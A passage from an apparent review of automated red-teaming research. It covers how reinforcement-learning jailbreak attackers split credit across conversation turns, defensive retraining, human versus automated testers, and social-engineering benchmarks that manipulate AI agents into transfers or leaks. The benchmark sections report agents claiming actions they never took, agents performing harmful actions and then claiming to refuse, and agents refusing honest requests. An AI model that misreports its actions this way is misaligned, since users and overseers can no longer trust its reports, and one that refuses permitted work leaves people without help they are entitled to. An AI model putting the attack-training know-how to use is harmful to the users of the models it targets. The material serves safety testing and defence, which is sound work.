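Suppose the shop's customer obtains the code word on the fourth turn. Removing the first turn lowers the score by 0.9, and removing the second or third makes no difference. The mean drop is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.42, so the three values of *z* are 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Their exponentials are 4.11, 0.49 and 0.49, or 81%, 10% and 10% of the sum. With a mixing weight of 0.5, the first turn gets a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 × 0.81, or about 1.71, and the second and third get about 0.65 each. The four weights average 1, so the conversation's total influence on training is unchanged.

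This correction is fairly gentle. With TRACE's default mixing weight of 0.4, the weights would change to 1.57 and 0.72, and no earlier turn's weight could fall below 0.6. Standardising also discards the size of the drops in score. If removing the first turn had lowered the score by only 0.09, the weights would have been the same, so small accidental differences can shift as much credit as the drop from removing a turn that made the attack possible.

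When *Not All Turns Matter* applied the removal test to successful conversations, 47.1% of earlier turns were necessary, meaning the attack failed without them, and 52.9% were redundant. In failed conversations, removing a turn made no difference 94.1% of the time and turned the failure into a success the other 5.9% of the time.

The paper acknowledges that these percentages are approximate. The last message was written for a conversation that included the removed turn. For example, if the customer's final message mentions "the voucher I told you about", removing the turn that introduced the voucher may confuse the target, and the turn will look necessary for that reason alone.

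### Dividing the blame for a failure

TRACE uses a different method for failed conversations, because they have no success to lose. Before the main training, TRACE trains an ordinary GRPO attacker against the same target and records how often a classifier labels the attacker's message safe, controversial or unsafe at each turn of its successful attacks. Against Qwen2.5 7B, 78% of first messages in successful attacks were safe, 8% controversial and 14% unsafe. By the fifth turn, 80% were unsafe.

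TRACE penalises a message in a failed conversation if its label is unusual for that turn. If *q* is the share of successful attacks with each label, the penalty is

$$B_t = \max\left(0, \; q_{\text{safe}}^2 + q_{\text{controversial}}^2 + q_{\text{unsafe}}^2 - q_{\text{observed}}\right)$$

The squares add up to 0.63 for the first turn, so an unsafe opening gets a penalty of 0.63 − 0.14, or 0.49, while a safe one gets none. On the fifth turn, an unsafe message gets no penalty and a safe one gets a penalty of 0.60. A second penalty applies if the message is less similar to the goal than those in the bottom quarter of successful attacks.

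TRACE adds the two penalties and converts them to weights that again average 1:

$$m_t = (1 - \lambda) + \lambda \, \frac{B_t}{\text{mean}(B)}$$

If the three turns of a failed dialogue have penalties of 0.49, 0 and 0, the default mixing weight of 0.4 gives them weights of 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6, so the first turn gets three times as much blame as each of the others. In the shop example, that first turn might be a customer demanding the code word straight away.

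Because the standard of comparison comes from an earlier attacker's successes, an attacker that tries a new approach and fails may get extra blame for being different, even if the approach was promising. TRACE also subtracts a small amount from the advantage of any turn that the target refuses, and more if the refusal comes early. This penalty adds a new reward signal rather than dividing the existing reward.

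### How much it matters at five turns

TRACE measured the effect of adding these parts one at a time. It trained a separate attacker against each of three small targets and gave each attacker one conversation of up to five turns per goal. The percentages are averages over the three targets and three test sets.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 29.0 |
| Uniform credit | 72.4 |
| With the removal test | 77.5 |
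| With the penalties for failed conversations | 81.6 |
| With the refusal penalty (full method) | 85.0 |

Reinforcement learning with uniform credit accounts for more than three quarters of the improvement. Dividing the credit more precisely adds about 9 points, a useful gain, and the refusal penalty adds the rest. An attacker can evidently learn a great deal in dialogues of this length even when the training signal doesn't identify which turns mattered.

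The gain is uncertain. The removal test added 7.5 points against GPT-OSS-20B and 6.0 against Qwen2.5 7B, but only 1.7 against Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's confidence intervals account for the choice of test goals but not for differences between training runs, which were large for DialTree. The HarmBench classifier also supplied both the training reward and the success rates in this comparison. TRACE still averaged 80.7% when GPT-4o judged its conversations with the same three targets, so most of its success against them was probably real. Feng and colleagues reported much lower figures for TRACE under a second judge, but they used a newer target.

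Park and colleagues report a headline success rate of 98.3% for the dynamic version of DC-GRPO. The attacker gets three conversations of up to five turns for each goal, and a harmful reply on any turn counts as a success. The rate is an average over four small open-weight targets and three test sets. It excludes GPT-OSS-20B, against which the same attacker succeeded on only 11% to 20% of goals.

Most of that 98.3% doesn't depend on how the credit is divided. Park and colleagues also trained an attacker with uniform credit from the last reply. With three conversations per goal, it succeeded 97.2% of the time against the model it had trained on, slightly more than the 96.8% for the dynamic version in the same comparison. A difference appears when each attacker has only one conversation:

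| Target | Uniform credit | DC-GRPO, dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.8 | 91.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.6 | 81.7 |

DC-GRPO's advantage on unseen targets comes almost entirely from Gemma. Credit assignment may not fully explain the advantage on Gemma, because the two attackers were also trained on different rewards. The uniform-credit attacker was rewarded only for a harmful last reply, while the DC-GRPO attacker was rewarded for harmful replies on every turn. The test counted harmful replies on any turn. Giving every turn the same credit for the total score would have been a closer comparison.

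More precise credit isn't always better, either. When Park and colleagues gave each message credit only for its immediate reply, success against the training target was 90.6% with three conversations, lower than with uniform credit. Training this way doesn't reward the attacker for preparing for later turns. But against GPT-OSS-20B, it did better than the dynamic version, with success rates of 27% to 31%, so the best way to divide credit may vary with the target.

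Xiong and colleagues likewise found that turn rewards helped most against the targets where uniform credit did worst. With three attempts per goal, turn rewards raised average success from 81.4% to 86.2%. The rate rose from 65.4% to 77.8% against Gemma 2 9B, but only from 92.1% to 92.3% against Qwen2.5 7B. When a target is easy to break, there is little room for improvement, and the attack may not need any early preparation to reward.

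Many of these conversations are also too short for the division of credit to matter much. TRACE's attacker averaged 2.77 turns when it trained with uniform credit, and the removal test applies only to successes of at least three turns. When Park and colleagues' dynamic attacker succeeded, it got its first harmful reply after 1.67 turns on average. Experiments with a five-turn limit are therefore a weak test of credit assignment, and a gain that is modest in them could be larger at fifty turns.

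### What the attacker learns about its target

The three targets also differed in what worked against them. Successful attacks on GPT-OSS-20B began more cautiously than those on Qwen, with safe first messages in 87% of them, and the attacker seldom recovered from an early refusal, though it often did against Qwen. TRACE's method for failed conversations builds such differences into training, which may help explain why its attackers transfer unevenly. The figures below are success rates with one conversation per goal, averaged over the three test sets.

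| Trained against | Tested on Qwen2.5 7B | Tested on GPT-OSS-20B | Tested on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.9 | 42.9 | 41.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.5 | 80.1 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0 | 51.2 | 78.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6 | 84.3 | 87.4 |

Attackers trained against the two more resistant models did well on Qwen, but the one trained against Qwen lost more than half of its success on other models. The attacker trained against both resistant models did best overall. It also reached 74.8% success on GPT-4o and 77.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which it had trained against.

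The refusal penalty explains part of this pattern. It helped against the training target but encouraged the attacker to exploit that model's particular limits. An attacker trained against Qwen succeeded on 66.2% of goals against GPT-OSS-20B without the penalty and 41.4% with it. An attacker trained against Gemma 3 succeeded on 70.2% of goals against Gemini 2.5 Pro without the penalty and 31.2% with it. The developers left the penalty out when they trained against two targets, so the last row of the table reflects both the missing penalty and the second target.

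A developer testing only one model might accept poor transfer in return for a higher success rate. Poor transfer matters more when the attacker has to train on a substitute for the model it will eventually test.

### Using the same signal for defence

If the removal test can find the turns that make an attack possible, a developer can train the target to respond differently at those turns. *Not All Turns Matter* ran its attacker on 5,000 harmful requests and obtained 4,464 successful conversations. The test identified 2,528 necessary earlier turns in them. At least 43% of the successful conversations therefore had no earlier turn identified as necessary, though some of these may have been too short to test.

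The researchers divided the turns into two groups. In one, the target's reply was harmless by itself but supported the later attack. They rewrote these replies to stay helpful but leave out details that would be easy to misuse. In the other, the reply was already harmful, and they replaced it with a refusal or a safe alternative. They then trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 7,000 pairs of replies to prefer the new version to the original.

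In the shop, the first group might include a reply explaining how staff check vouchers. Refusing to discuss vouchers would annoy honest customers, so the retrained model would answer the question without describing the internal check.

The training cut TRACE's success rate from 87.8% to 9.4%. It also cut the success rate of ActorAttack, which approaches its goal through related people or things, from 47.2% to 15.7%, and that of the tree-search attacker from *MUSE* from 51.6% to 1.9%. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 86.5% to 84.5%, while accuracy on two other tests of general ability stayed the same or rose slightly.

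Most of the protection didn't depend on finding the harmless-looking turns. When the researchers trained the model only on the harmful replies, the three attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time on average, compared with 9.0% when they included the harmless-looking turns as well. Those turns may have helped preserve the model's abilities, because accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions was 35.6% with them and 32.0% without. That test has only a few hundred questions, so the difference could be chance. Training a new attacker against the defended model would be a harder test of the defence.

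### Dividing credit over longer conversations

TRACE, TROJail and DC-GRPO were all developed with a limit of five turns, and each would have different problems in a much longer conversation.

The removal test takes one extra call to the target for every earlier turn. A successful five-turn conversation takes four extra calls, and a 50-turn one would take 49, each with nearly the whole conversation as input. This has added few calls so far because most successes are short. In training against GPT-OSS-20B, TRACE averaged 3.16 target calls per conversation, compared with 3.08 for uniform credit.

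Interchangeable turns are a more basic problem. Suppose the customer mentions the lost voucher on the second turn and again on the tenth, and either mention is enough for the attack to succeed. Removing one leaves the other in place, so both appear redundant, even though the attack would fail if both were removed. This would probably happen more often in long conversations, which contain more repetition. TRACE could be changed to remove pairs of turns, as Belaire and colleagues do with words, but the number of pairs of earlier turns grows from 6 in a five-turn conversation to 1,176 in a fifty-turn one. Removing blocks of ten turns would require fewer tests but would show only roughly where the important turns were.

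The weights would also correct less of the error in longer dialogues. If one earlier turn in a five-turn success is necessary and the other three are redundant, TRACE's default settings reduce the redundant turns' share of the total credit from 60% under uniform credit to 43%. If one earlier turn in a fifty-turn success is necessary and the other 48 are redundant, the redundant turns' share would fall only from 96% to 84%.

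TROJail's turn rewards could have the opposite problem of overwhelming the outcome. The first message gets credit for the sum of all later turn rewards. If every turn is half a standard deviation below average, that sum is −2.5 over five turns and −25 over fifty, while the outcome part of the advantage usually stays somewhere near 1 or −1. The weight on the turn rewards would have to shrink as conversations grew. However, Xiong and colleagues found that their attacker, trained with five turns, kept improving when given more turns in testing, so what it learned was useful beyond its training length.

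DC-GRPO normalises the returns at each turn, which prevents this kind of growth but doesn't remove the noise. If the scores of different replies varied independently and equally, the standard deviation of the first turn's return would be about three times as large with fifty turns as with five. Reliably detecting the effect of a message that improved only its own reply would then take about ten times as many attempts. A discount factor below 1 would reduce the noise but give less credit for early preparation. Park and colleagues leave much longer conversations to future work.

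Comparing conversations at the same turn also becomes less fair as they diverge. In the shop example, C's third message gets the same credit as A's, although C's attacker already had half of the code word. By the thirtieth turn, one attacker might be missing a single letter while another has learned nothing, and the better score would be weak evidence of a better thirtieth message.

Researchers who train agents for long tasks face the same difficulty. Park and colleagues describe two methods, GiGPO and HGPO, that compare actions taken from the same or similar situations in different attempts. This suits an agent that keeps returning to the same web page, but two open-ended conversations rarely reach the same point. DialTree avoids this problem by branching several conversations from one shared history. Other agent methods measure progress towards a known correct answer or a checkable result,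 but according to *Not All Turns Matter*, most jailbreaks have neither. The code word is an exception because a judge can count the letters.

A learned value model seems better suited to long conversations in principle. It can estimate the chance of success at each point in a conversation from the outcomes of similar ones, without an exact match or a new call to the target for every turn. It also credits a message as soon as that estimate improves, so the credit depends less on later turns. But the model has to learn to make these estimates from the attacker's own conversations, and if long attacks rarely succeed, it will have few successes to learn from.

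Belaire and colleagues tested their attacker in conversations of up to 30 turns, with the target seeing the full history. It succeeded on 95% of HarmBench goals against Llama 3.1 8B and 55% against GPT-4o. The 30 in their metric, ASR@30, refers to turns in one conversation rather than separate attempts. Successful attacks took only about four turns on average, so even this test provides little evidence about whether learned values can identify a useful message 20 or 30 turns before the attack succeeds.

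## Do automated attackers find what human testers find?

The experiments described so far mostly compare how often different automated attackers succeed. They don't show whether any attacker finds the weaknesses that a skilled person would. In 2024, automated attacks often missed those weaknesses, but they were much weaker then than they are now.

### Expert testers in 2024

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human testers try 240 HarmBench requests on four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with an added defence. Most of the testers had worked on at least three leading models before their release. They used an ordinary chat window and had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success.

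The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the targets. The human testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six attacks combined, even when a request counted as achieved if any one attack achieved it. The fourth target, a closed system called CYGNET, had resisted every automated attack in its developers' own tests, but the human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests against it.

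In a separate test, the testers attacked a model whose developers had used a technique called machine unlearning to try to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. The testers tried to recover the answers to 43 questions. They succeeded on about 17 more questions than the best single automated attack (39.6 percentage points) and about 11 more than all six attacks combined (25.6 points). They had no biosecurity training and found half an hour too short, so this time they had no time limit. They worked for 240 hours in total, more than five hours per question.

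These gaps don't measure only what people contribute, because all six automated attacks sent a single message, while 91.6% of the testers' successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn. A multi-turn automated attacker such as Crescendo might have closed much of the gap, but Li and colleagues left it out because its code wasn't yet available. The testers' extra turns may not have been necessary, since nobody asked them to try with one message. The automated attacks also had advantages. Two used the target's internal workings, which the testers couldn't see, and all six cost far less to run. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison.

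A low success rate for automated attacks was a poor guide to what people could do. Human testers broke CYGNET more often than they broke a related open defence, although CYGNET had looked stronger under automated attack. Some kinds of request, including harassment and bullying, were also easier for people than for automated attackers.

Newer automated attackers can hold conversations, adapt to replies and train on their own successes. *AgenticRed* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to design the attacking system. The resulting attacker succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against several proprietary models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, none of which were used in the search. Five people checked a sample of 200 replies and mostly agreed with the judge. Because the attacker scored 100%, HarmBench cannot show whether a person would have done better on those models.

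Trained attackers still have trouble with unfamiliar goals. Training raised the success rate of Padmakumar and colleagues' best attacker from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had practised, but only from 21% to 29% on new kinds. Part of this weakness came from the test, because an earlier step had changed the details of some new goals so much that every attacker scored zero on them. Even so, most of what the attacker learned seems to have been specific to its training goals. A human tester can at least think about a new goal, though no human testers tried these ones.

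### People who chose to automate

A larger study reached the opposite conclusion about people and machines. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attack attempts on Crucible, a public site where players try to extract secrets from guarded models, much as in the shop example. Players could type into a chat window or connect their own programs. The researchers counted how often a player eventually solved a challenge:

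| Approach | Player–challenge pairs | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9 |
| Automated and manual | 187 | 63.1 |
| Manual only | about 6,280 | 47.6 |

The first two groups together give the study's headline figure of 69.5% for automation. But the study counts any script a player wrote as "automated", including simple brute force, so these results are for people using programs, not for language models attacking on their own.

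The players also chose whether to automate. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to write a script for an easy challenge, so automated attempts tend to be on harder ones. Based on the published figures for each challenge, manual players would have solved roughly 48% if they had faced the same mix of challenges as the automated group. That is almost exactly what they did solve, so the choice of challenges doesn't explain the gap.

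The difference might come from who chooses to automate. Someone who writes a program to attack a chatbot is probably more skilled and committed than the typical player, and 41% of Crucible's players never solved anything. The study didn't measure skill separately, so we can't tell how the same people would have done by hand.

Persistence also confounds the result. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, which would favour automation even if its messages were no better. The sorting method strengthens this effect, because the researchers began by labelling any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. Classifiers and language models then sorted the less obvious cases, and the researchers think too many manual sessions were labelled as automated.

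Manual players did better on five of the 30 challenges. Judging from the percentages, very few people automated these, and on four of them one more automated success would have reversed the result. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people are better at challenges that need creative reasoning, while automation suits systematic exploration. Their timings only partly fit this. On one challenge they class as systematic exploration, successful manual players took 3.9 minutes and successful automated ones took 25.8. Across all challenges, the median was 1.5 minutes for manual players and 11.6 for automated ones, but this comparison favours manual play because challenges that could be solved quickly rarely needed a script.

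All seven researchers worked at Dreadnode, which created Crucible and develops automated red-teaming tools. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) later cited the 69.5% and 47.6% figures in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* as a reason to build the company's red-teaming agent. Pearce and Landers worked on both papers. Dreadnode thus had a commercial interest in the result, although counting the mixed attempts as automated lowered the headline figure. The self-selection of players is a more serious problem than this commercial interest.

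### An average tester, the best tester and a crowd

Suppose 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of getting the shop's code word. The chance that at least one of them gets it is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. An automated attacker with a 60% chance would do far better than the average person but clearly worse than the group as a whole.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) discusses the difficulty of comparing an automated search with participants in a public contest. Contest entrants range from experts to beginners, and some submit the same thing repeatedly, so an average can make people look weaker than they are. A machine may also need many more attempts than a person and still finish sooner, so the number of attempts before the first success is a poor measure of either.

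Their comparison covered 29 scenarios of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

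Even this comparison was unequal. Hundreds of people might attempt one scenario, while the automated search had a single run, and Nasr and colleagues expect it would have done considerably better with several independent runs. Individual participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. A fairer test would give each person the same number of attempts on every scenario and give the search as many independent runs as there are people.

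In OpenAI's more recent comparison, the automated attacker succeeded much more often than human testers. For *GPT-Red*, OpenAI took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against the same target, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of cases and the human testers in 13%, according to OpenAI figures reported in InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026).

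Part of this lead comes from practice on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human average when it had to write one attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target first, and GPT-Red, which was trained to work this way, did better still. OpenAI's comparison also uses average success rates, so the 13% is weak evidence about the strongest participants or about the contest entrants as a group.

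The goal and place of each attack in this test were fixed in advance, so GPT-Red had to write text that worked there but didn't have to notice that the place was vulnerable. OpenAI's researchers also warn in a footnote that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. Outside researchers can't easily look for such cases because OpenAI keeps the model in-house (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*).

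### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Models are improving faster than people's skills. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried to predict what this means for human testers. They had language models attack each other in more than 600 pairings, using four prompted attacks, including Crescendo and the tree search described earlier. They measured each model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

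More capable models were both better attackers and harder targets. What mattered most was the difference between the two sides. If *a* is the attacker's exam score and *t* the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The logarithms stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The typical relation between this gap and the attack success rate was

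$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

The success rate here is the best result from the four attacks, with up to 25 tries per goal. The formula gives these predictions:

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 70% | 70% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

Panfilov and colleagues then applied the formula to a human tester with an assumed exam score of 89.8%. The tester would succeed on about 11% of goals against a model that scores 95%, and the rate would keep falling as models improved. They conclude that manual red-teaming will become much harder and that automated attackers will have to do more of the testing.

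The trend among models is fairly strong, but no human testers took part in the study, so the forecast for people depends on an analogy between models and people. An exam score may be a poor measure of how well a person attacks. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people keep learning and can carry a trick from one goal to another, which the four attacks don't do. A tester can also use an AI model as an assistant, and the attacking side then becomes more capable with each new model.

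A target's resistance to attack also depends on more than its general capability. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. Panfilov and colleagues warn that special training could likewise make a weak model a much stronger attacker than its score would predict. SEMA-Auto was trained against GPT-6 Astra, and its results against that model support this warning.

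In the same study, attackers' success correlated more strongly with their exam scores in psychology and other social sciences than with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness. The correlations can't establish this, because capable models do well on nearly every part of the exam. If it's true, people may have less of a lasting advantage in manipulation than they expect.

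At least one developer of automated tools thinks people still have that advantage. In a May 2026 interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said that skilled people outperform Dreadnode's agent at long-horizon reasoning and at social engineering that depends heavily on context. He said they also do better with new chains of exploits and new kinds of system. His opinion carries some weight because it runs against his company's interest, but nobody had formally compared the agent with expert testers, which Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their paper.

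### Attackers that refuse

An automated attacker can also fail because it refuses to attack. Safety training teaches models to decline harmful requests, and a request to write a jailbreak often looks harmful. If the attacker refuses, the test records no success, and a careless reader may think the target resisted an attack that never took place.

Panfilov and colleagues dealt with this by removing the safety training from 22 open-weight models, retraining each on about 1,500 harmful examples before using it as an attacker. They then measured each model's exam score again to check whether the retraining had changed its abilities. OpenAI's researchers used an internal "helpful-only" model, one without the usual refusals, for several of their experiments. Outside testers don't have such versions of the leading closed models, so they often have to use a less capable attacker. Against a target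 that scores 60% on the exam, Panfilov and colleagues' formula predicts a 71% success rate for an attacker that scores 80% and a 49% success rate for one that scores 70%.

Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model directing Dreadnode's agent sometimes declined to set up legitimate tests, and that leading models with strong safety training refuse to help with sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons. Automated testing may therefore be least thorough on the subjects where a failure would do the most damage. For its main case study, Dreadnode used Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge. This avoided most refusals, but the model was judging its own attacks.

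Human testers also have limits on these subjects. Li and colleagues' testers lacked the biology training to make quick progress on the unlearned model. Repeated exposure to violent or abusive material can cause testers lasting distress, which is one of the main arguments for automating this work.

### Dividing the work

In Dreadnode's case study, a single operator described 68 goals in ordinary language, and the agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. It reported a success rate of about 85% and 232 critical findings. People still have to decide which findings are real, rather than mistakes by the judge, and which matter for a particular product. Dheekonda and colleagues also leave it to people to choose what to test.

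OpenAI has used attacks from early versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, the researchers sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also excluded some types of task from training and tested the model on attacks people wrote for the 2025 contest.

The human attacks are a useful check because a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks might learn to resist only attacks in that style. None of the human attacks worked on GPT-5.6, though a grading error made one look successful. New attacks that GPT-Red wrote for the same scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time.

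However, these results leave open whether people can still break the model. The human attacks were a fixed set written against older models, whereas GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks against GPT-5.6 itself. Giving human testers the same access would be a much harder test.

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, argue that companies should use automation to build testers' expertise rather than to replace testers. They compare red-teaming with content moderation, which platforms automated to save money and handle more material. Their systems removed harmless posts, such as pictures of breastfeeding, and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar because they couldn't follow the local context. The researchers expect automated red-teaming to have the same weakness with misinformation and bias, where the harm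 depends on a community's norms.

This argument relies on an analogy to moderation systems that were much less capable than current language models. But the practical suggestions don't depend on the analogy. An expert could write one good attack and have a model produce many variations of it, or software could blur disturbing images so that testers can assess them with less distress.

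## Can an automated attacker test whether an AI agent can be manipulated?

Most of the attackers described so far try to make a model write something it shouldn't. When the target is an agent, they can instead try to make it take an action it shouldn't. If the shop's model can issue refunds, a customer who talks it into an undeserved one costs the shop money, regardless of what the model wrote.

### Checking what the agent did

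Whether an agent took an action is easier to verify than whether its reply is harmful. A judge has to decide if a reply is dangerous enough to count, but a shop's accounts show whether a refund went out. If the attacker's training reward also comes from those accounts, the attacker has less opportunity to exploit a judge's mistakes.

An agent's replies can differ from its actions. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal, across 14 domains. Each of its 3,876 attack tasks has a check on the state of the simulated service. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused the request in their reply, so a judge that read only the reply would have recorded a safe outcome. The attacks either plant instructions in material the agent reads or make a harmful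 request directly, so they give little evidence about gradual manipulation.

The opposite error also occurs. *SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026) counted how often agents claimed to have done something, such as calling the police, without using any tool. Claude Opus 4.6 did this 195 times in 160 Chinese-language tasks.

Records show what happened, but someone still has to decide whether it was harmful. In *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), a simulated caller tries to defraud a bank's agent. A transfer between a customer's own accounts is normally fine, but unsafe if the caller has already admitted that the money belongs to someone else. *FraudBench* therefore has separate requirements for each of its 107 tasks.

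A benchmark may have access to the records and still not use them. Pai and Xian report that four agents handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of the tasks safely, but only a language-model judge scored the agents. Automatic checks of tool calls and account changes were still planned. Pai and Xian warn that such a judge can pass an unsafe conversation, for instance when the caller obtains private data before the agent refuses.

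### A con artist with a written plan

SEA (Social Engineering Attack Benchmark) tests personal assistants that manage someone's messages, payments and passwords. It has 320 tasks in eight areas of daily life, half in Chinese and half in English, and more than 30 simulated applications. An attack succeeds if the environment's logs show an unauthorised transfer or a leak of sensitive information.

The attacker can only send the agent messages from outside, though these may contain links to fake websites. The tasks have four levels, which differ in what the attacker knows about the user and what happens when the agent tries to check the attacker's story.

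| Level | What the attacker knows | What the agent finds when it checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | Contacts answer truthfully |
| 2 | Basic identity and family details | Contacts answer truthfully |
| 3 | Detailed records, such as payments and medical history | Nobody can be reached and searches find nothing |
| 4 | The same as level 3 | Accomplices confirm the story |

GPT-5.4 plays both the attacker and the accomplices. It follows a human-written plan for each task, with an assumed identity and a series of requests that usually grow in size. The attacker uses the first three turns to build trust, then introduces its story and applies pressure, switching tactics if the agent refuses. Its tactics include impersonating relatives, claiming authority, inventing urgency and appealing to emotion. It gives up after five refusals in a row.

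He, Han and colleagues don't state a maximum number of turns, but two of the conversations they publish last 30 and 40 turns. Agents recognised the attack after about 38 turns on average. That figure is an overestimate, because it includes attacks the agent never recognised, counted as if the agent had recognised them on the last possible turn.

All 11 agents fell for some of the attacks. The table below gives percentages for seven of the agents. The last column comes from a separate set of 40 honest requests in Chinese, which the agents could verify.

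| Agent | Successful attacks, Chinese | Successful attacks, English | Honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5 | 38.8 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0 | 72.5 | 5.0 |
| Seed-2.0 | 79.4 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3 | 90.0 | 0.0 |

General caution explains much of GPT-5.4's low rate in Chinese, since the model also refused nearly half of the honest requests. Agents seldom checked a story before acting on it. In the Chinese tasks, they verified only about 14.5% of the claims they could have, even though they had standard instructions to confirm suspicious requests independently.

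He, Han and colleagues found that attacks became much more successful at level 3, and they attribute this to the agent no longer having any way to check. But the experiment can't separate this effect from those of two other changes at that level. The attacker also knows more, and its plan has five to eight steps instead of one to three. A longer plan gives the agent more chances to make a mistake, and one payment is enough for the attack to count as a success.

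A follow-up from the same laboratory got different results. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on 608 tasks in which the attacker could also send forged images, documents, videos, websites and applications. The attacker's average success rate rose only from 18.2% at level 2 to 19.9% at level 3, then to 27.4% when accomplices joined. Rates ranged from 7.1% against Claude Opus 5 to 34.5% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 also completed only 17.9% of honest requests, so its low rate again reflects caution as well as skill at spotting fraud.

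Forgeries raised the attacker's average success from 19.9% to 29.2% on 86 of the level 3 scenarios, even though agents checked more of the attacker's claims when they had forged material to look at. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol trusted a travel offer because a screenshot, a brochure, a website and an application were all consistent, but the attacker controlled all four.

The results also depend on the attacker model. He, Zheng and colleagues used DeepSeek-v4-Pro for their main results, then repeated the tests on three agents with GPT-5.4 as the attacker. The success rate rose by about five percentage points against two of the agents and fell by about six against the third, but the ranking of the three agents stayed the same.

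### Whether patience pays

SEA also includes a second version of every task, in which the attacker adds blunt commands to its messages, such as telling the agent to ignore its safety rules. In Chinese, these commands raised the attacker's success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 68.8%, but lowered it against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because they made that agent more cautious.

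The commands made little difference to how often Qwen3-8B fell for an attack, but its average loss dropped from ¥3,536 to ¥891 per task. Losses were smaller for most models, and He, Han and colleagues suggest this is because the commands interrupt the gradual increase in the attacker's requests, so an agent either pays a small amount early or refuses altogether. A success rate counts small and large losses equally, so it can miss the main benefit an attacker gets from building trust, which is a larger payment.

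A long conversation can also help the agent, if it remembers what the caller has revealed. Pai and Xian test this with 17 tasks in which the caller makes several linked attempts. After an early request fails or reveals a dishonest purpose, the caller makes another that would be acceptable without the earlier one. On average, the four agents handled 37% of these tasks safely, compared with 60% of the other 90 tasks. The sample is small and each agent had one try per task, but the gap suggests that agents often don't consider earlier requests when judging a new one.

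Three turns of friendly conversation is still a short time to build trust. Some real fraudsters spend weeks building it, and neither SEA nor FraudBench tests an agent that hears from the same person over many days.

### What an attacker learns when only the outcome counts

SEA's attacker follows a person's plan, but Slingshot, the attacker from *David vs. Goliath*, had to find its own plan by reinforcement learning, without any examples of successful attacks. Slingshot is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with no tools. It has to persuade a 32-billion-parameter target model to use tools in ways the target would normally refuse. The target works in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging environments, and Slingshot sees only its replies and shortened tool results.

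Its reward combines a check of the environment with several judgements about the conversation:

$$R = (R_{\text{success}} + R_{\text{shape}}) \times P_{\text{quit}} \times P_{\text{refusal}} \times P_{\text{gibberish}}$$

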